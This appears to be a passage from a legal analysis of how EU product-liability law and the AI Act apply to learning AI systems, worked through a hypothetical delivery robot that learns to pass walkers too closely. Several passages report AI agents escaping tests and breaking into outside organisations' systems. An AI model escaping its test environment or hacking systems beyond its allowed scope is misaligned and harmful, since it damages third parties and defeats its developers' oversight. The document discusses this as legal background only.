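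A pedestrian on a public pavement has at least as good a case as a patient. But the Court also said the exemption covers uses the producer did not intend, such as use before manufacture is complete. The developer could argue that its prototype was unfinished, although it did intend the trial.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, cites Commission guidance under which a product enters service when its end user first uses it for its intended purpose. A delivery robot would therefore enter service during a pilot that delivers real groceries, but not while driving laps of a closed yard. An empty robot practising on a public pavement falls between these cases, and the strict approach in *Veedfald* slightly favours the pedestrian.

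By the same criterion, an AI laboratory has probably put an unreleased agent into service if staff in its Paris office use it every day to write code. It is harder to say that about a model that escapes from a test in California.

In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, raised the related question of whether a developer can escape liability by saying that it lost control of the product against its will. Recital 49 of the European Union's directive excuses a manufacturer if "a person other than themselves" caused the loss of control. This fits a stolen model better than an escaped one, since an AI agent is not a legal person. But the developer may not need the recital, because under the directive's article the defence depends only on whether the developer released the product.

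### The research exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act, which regulates safety but does not provide compensation, has a similar boundary. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the research exemption covers testing, including the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations.

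Pistillo reads both exemptions narrowly. The research exemption applies only if scientific research is the system's sole purpose, and the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions, usually on a laboratory scale. A model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would qualify, but a model that a company uses to improve its next commercial model probably would not. The testing exemption ends once the company puts the system to use, even if only its own staff use it.

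This matters for bootstrapping, because a laboratory may use an unreleased model for months to produce training material for its successor. Pistillo accepts that the Act does not explicitly cover internal use. One recital even excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that breaks into systems holding personal records would probably affect people's rights and so fall outside this exclusion.

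The Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models must manage serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its first large training run. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with the software service RubyGems. The Commission's reading makes sense for a model headed to market, since the developer needs to start managing those risks before release. It is weaker for a model that is never released, and Gori sees no clear consensus about models still in testing.

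A ruling may not come soon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, despite the exemption for research.

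### What negligence law covers before release

Negligence law also applies before release, because a company owes other people reasonable care whether or not its product is on sale. Article 2(4) of the directive leaves national claims based on fault intact. The developer's control during testing also helps the claimant. The developer decides where the system runs, what it can reach and who watches it, so it has no customer to blame. OpenAI was in this situation when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

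This result is still odd because a developer has the most control before release, yet that is when an injured person is least likely to have a claim that doesn't require proof of fault. A developer that tests its robots in a closed yard endangers no pedestrians, so it would owe them nothing under strict liability. This weakens the objection that strict liability would discourage testing, which supporters of the exemption could raise.

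The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability might close this gap in American states that adopted it, because it treats a frontier model as a product whether or not anyone has released it. But a court could still apply the state's usual requirement that the defendant sold or supplied the product.

### Release and the defence that the defect came later

By selling the robots to the chain in January 2027, the developer places them on the market and loses its first defence. Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer has another defence if it proves that the defect probably did not exist at release, or that it arose afterwards. This is fair to a ladder maker whose customer saws halfway through a rung, but the robots' developer could also use it by showing that every robot left walkers plenty of room on its first day.

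Article 11(2) takes this defence away if the defect comes from one of the following and is within the manufacturer's control:

- software, including updates
- a connected digital service that the product needs
- the lack of an update needed for safety
- a substantial modification

Control means that the manufacturer makes or agrees to the change, or can supply updates itself or through someone else. Because the ability to supply updates is enough, a developer that stopped updating the robots in week 10 but still could is in control in week 30. American pollution law doesn't hold lenders liable for a similar power they never used, but a lender only financed the plant, whereas the developer designed the robots.

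Recital 50 says that a manufacturer should remain liable for defects that arise later from "machine-learning algorithms" within its control. The developer is therefore responsible if its own weekly retraining gives the robots an unsafe habit that makes them defective, even though they were safe at launch.

If the developer had corrected the scoring rule in week 25 but the chain, as the robots' owner, had ignored the safety update, Recital 51 would protect the developer from a claim that it had failed to supply a fix. It would probably not excuse the developer for the close passing itself, which the robots had learned through the developer's earlier updates. The walker would also have a strong negligence claim against the chain.

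### When learning turns an old product into a new one

Under recital 39, a product becomes a new one when someone substantially modifies it and then supplies it or puts it into service. Rules on product safety may define what counts as substantial. Where they don't, the directive requires two things:

1. The change affects the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it.
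2. The change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

Under Recital 40, if an AI system's continual learning amounts to a substantial modification, the law should treat the changed product as released when the change occurs.

For robots sold in 2027 and retrained by their developer, this makes little difference to the later-defect defence, which is already unavailable, but it does affect how long people can sue. Claims normally expire ten years after release. Under recital 58, a new period starts after a substantial modification but not after a minor update, so the time limit might never expire for a system that keeps being substantially modified.

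It can be difficult to tell when updates have turned a system into a new product. Suppose the robots left walkers 100 cm of room at launch and 3 cm less after each weekly update. By week 30 they would leave only 10 cm, although no single update looks important. The definition refers to the product's *original* performance and the *initial* risk assessment, so a court should add the changes together. If it treated any gap under 50 cm as a new hazard, the robots would become a new product in week 17, when the gap shrank to 49 cm.

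### Robots released before 9 December 2026

The date matters most for older systems. Suppose the developer had sold the same robots on 1 October 2026, and one hit the walker 30 weeks later, on 29 April 2027. The robots would start out under the 1985 rules, which have no software exception to the later-defect defence and none of the new presumptions that help claimants prove their case.

The walker could argue that the new directive applies anyway:

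1. By 28 January 2027, the end of week 17, learning had substantially modified the robots.
2. Under recitals 39 and 40, the modified robots were a new product, released on that day.
3. A product released on 28 January 2027 falls under the new directive.

Product Law Perspective (2026) gives a similar account of the transition, in which older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. An ordinary update is probably not enough, since under recital 58 it does not change the original product's time limit.

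The developer has a serious answer to this interpretation of the directive. Article 2 makes no exception for modified products, a recital can't create one, and recital 63 gives legal certainty as the reason for not covering older products. The walker's reading still seems better, because few people would object to applying the 2028 rules to a 2025 machine that a company rebuilt in 2028, and a machine that changes as much through learning poses the same danger.

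Even on that reading, the result can depend on a few centimetres. If a court set the threshold at 75 cm, the robots would have crossed it in week 9, on 3 December 2026, six days before the new rules began. The walker would then have to identify a second substantial modification after the rules began.

The definition is also awkward for careful developers. If the initial risk assessment had listed close passing as something the robots might learn, the change would have been foreseen and therefore not substantial, and the robots would have stayed under the old rules. (Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that its provider planned and documented in advance similarly do not count as substantial.) The risk assessment could still be used against the developer in a negligence claim.

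### When someone else retrains the system

Suppose the chain takes over the weekly retraining in 2028, using its own servers and data from its own robots' trips. Under Article 8(2) of the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) gives an AI system's continuous learning as a possible example of such a modification. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* warns that deployers can inadvertently become liable as manufacturers.

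The Future of Life Institute's bill deals with the same problem through an exception for "substantial alteration". The two rules differ in several ways.

| | Article 8(2) of the directive | The model bill's exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose change counts | Anyone's, if it is outside the original manufacturer's control | Anyone's except the frontier developer's |
| What must be unforeseen | A change that the initial risk assessment did not foresee | A change that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at its last update |
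| Link to the injury | The modifier escapes if it proves that the defect relates to a part it did not change | The alteration must be a direct enough cause of the harm |
| Original developer | Still liable unless it proves a defence | No longer the manufacturer for that harm |
| Burden of proof | Not stated for the modification itself | On the developer |

The second row shows a weakness in the directive. Where the directive's own definition applies, a developer that writes a cursory risk assessment leaves more changes unforeseen, which makes it easier to treat the chain as the manufacturer. Under the bill, the developer gains nothing by failing to think ahead, because the test is what it could reasonably have foreseen.

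The burden of proof matters when nobody has kept the old versions. Under the directive, the walker would probably have to prove the substantial modification to sue the chain as a manufacturer. The developer would have to prove its defence, for instance that the defect probably arose after release. Under the bill, the developer must show that a substantial alteration more likely than not occurred, and that it caused the harm. If the evidence is missing, the developer remains the manufacturer.

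Whether the chain's retraining is outside the developer's control depends on whether the developer consented to it. If the developer sold the robots with a retraining tool and a manual for it, it presumably consented, and Article 8(2) would not apply to the chain. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making it technically possible to connect one. A court could take the same view of a developer that only failed to lock its software. A developer that can still send updates may also remain in control, though a court might hesitate to hold it responsible for retraining it had expressly forbidden.

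The walker is therefore, unexpectedly, better off if the developer had lost control. If the developer consented to the retraining, it owes €400,000 but can pay only €100,000. If the chain retrained the robots on its own initiative, the chain counts as a manufacturer and can pay the full amount. The developer could also be liable in the second case, since its scoring rule was flawed from the start, unless the chain had replaced the rule with its own.

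The bill would be much less likely to move liability away from the original developer. Under the bill, routine fine-tuning is not a substantial alteration, and neither is any modification the developer should have known its release would enable. If the bill covered the base model, the laboratory would remain its manufacturer even after a smaller company trained it to drive robots. The walker would still have to prove a defect in the model itself.

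### Downloadable weights

A laboratory that publishes its weights gives up much of this control. Moonshot, for example, cannot recall every copy of the model that Cursor used to build Composer 2.5. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a company that installed it would have to repeat its own training.

The directive's open-source exemption does not protect a laboratory that publishes its weights commercially, which under recital 14 can include supplying them in exchange for personal data. The laboratory's liability then depends on whether offering a new version counts as the ability to supply updates. The wording of Article 4 could cover that, but a court would have good reason to decide that it doesn't, because under recital 51 manufacturers are not responsible for updates whose installation they can't control.

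The laboratory could then use the later-defect defence for anything a copy learned after publication, but would stay liable for defects already in the weights when it published them. Izquierdo Grau (2026) notes in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* that people can download digital products and later build them into other products outside the manufacturer's control. A company that does this and sells the result is the manufacturer of what it sells. Article 8(2) is harder to apply to someone who only fine-tunes the model. Freshfields points out that the AI Act has no explicit concept of substantial modification for general-purpose models, so courts would have less to guide them.

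The bill keeps the laboratory responsible for much more. Under it, a laboratory should know that people will retrain published weights, so ordinary retraining is no excuse. The bill also treats a developer that released the weights as a manufacturer when several frontier developers contributed to the model.

The best argument for this is that publishing the weights was the last decision the laboratory fully controlled, and the laboratory knew it was irreversible. In that respect, the laboratory is much like the driver with epilepsy who chose to set off. But almost any retraining is foreseeable in a general sense, so the exception might almost never succeed, and laboratories might stop publishing weights that many small companies use safely.

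A court could ask what the laboratory was able to test before publishing the model. The laboratory could have checked how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safety training, which is a known danger, but not how one buyer's robots would behave after 30 weeks on one city's pavements.

### A change that nobody made

Both rules about other people's changes assume that somebody made the change, which may not be true with continual learning. Suppose the chain disconnects the robots from the developer's servers to save money, but leaves the learning function on and never touches the software. The robots keep learning on board from their own trips and start to pass too close.

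The directive's definition of a substantial modification does not mention a person, and recital 40 includes continuous learning. But Article 8(2) applies to a natural or legal person "that substantially modifies" a product. The walker could argue that the chain modified the robots by supplying the trips and leaving the function on. The chain would answer that it only used the robots as their developer had designed them. Its answer is better, because otherwise anyone who bought a learning vacuum cleaner could become a manufacturer by using it and then lending it to a neighbour's business.

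Mukherjee and Chang describe this kind of entanglement between people and machine, but a court can apply the directive sensibly without resolving it. If no other person modified the robots, no new manufacturer replaces the developer. The developer would then argue, under the later-defect defence, that it lost control when the chain disconnected the robots. The walker has a good reply, because the developer supplied the learning algorithm, and Recital 50 treats software as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it.

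Article 4 is less helpful to the walker, because the developer could no longer send updates after the disconnection. If a court applied the article strictly, the developer might escape liability for a habit that nobody else had caused either. The walker would then have to argue instead that the scoring rule made the robots defective from the start.

The bill's rule is simpler. It defines an alteration as a modification "by a person other than the frontier AI developer", so learning that no person directed doesn't count, and the developer remains the manufacturer. That seems the right default, because the developer chose to sell a system that changes itself. The developer can also build in limits on what the system may learn, or make learning stop when the connection ends.

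### Which company answers for the robots

The table applies the directive to four versions of the case. It leaves out any separate negligence claim against the chain, through which the walker could recover the full €400,000.

| When the robot hit the walker | Who answers | What the walker would probably collect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a pavement trial before any sale | The developer, if it was careless or if the trial counts as putting the robot into service | At most €100,000 |
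| Soon after the sale, through a defect present at launch | The developer | €100,000 |
| In week 30, after the developer's weekly retraining | The developer | €100,000 |
| After the chain had substantially modified the robots without the developer's consent | The chain, and perhaps the developer | €400,000 |

In the original case, the developer was still retraining the robots, so it could not avoid liability by proving that they were safe in January. Its chances would have been better only if it had sold the robots before 9 December 2026 and a court had rejected the walker's reading of recital 40.

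The EU's Court of Justice could settle that question for every older system that is still learning. A ruling may take a long time, because a national court first has to refer a suitable case. The Court ruled in Veedfald's case in May 2001, more than ten years after the operation in November 1990. Legislators could act sooner by stating in the directive's articles whether learning can bring an older product under the new rules, whether a trial in a public place counts as putting a product into service, and who counts as the manufacturer when a system changes without anyone deciding to change it.

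Courts would also need to know when the robots changed. A weekly record of how much room they left, kept with the initial risk assessment, would let a judge date the modification to within a few days. Without that record, the walker and the developer might not know whether the 1985 rules or the new ones applied, even if they agreed on every point of law.
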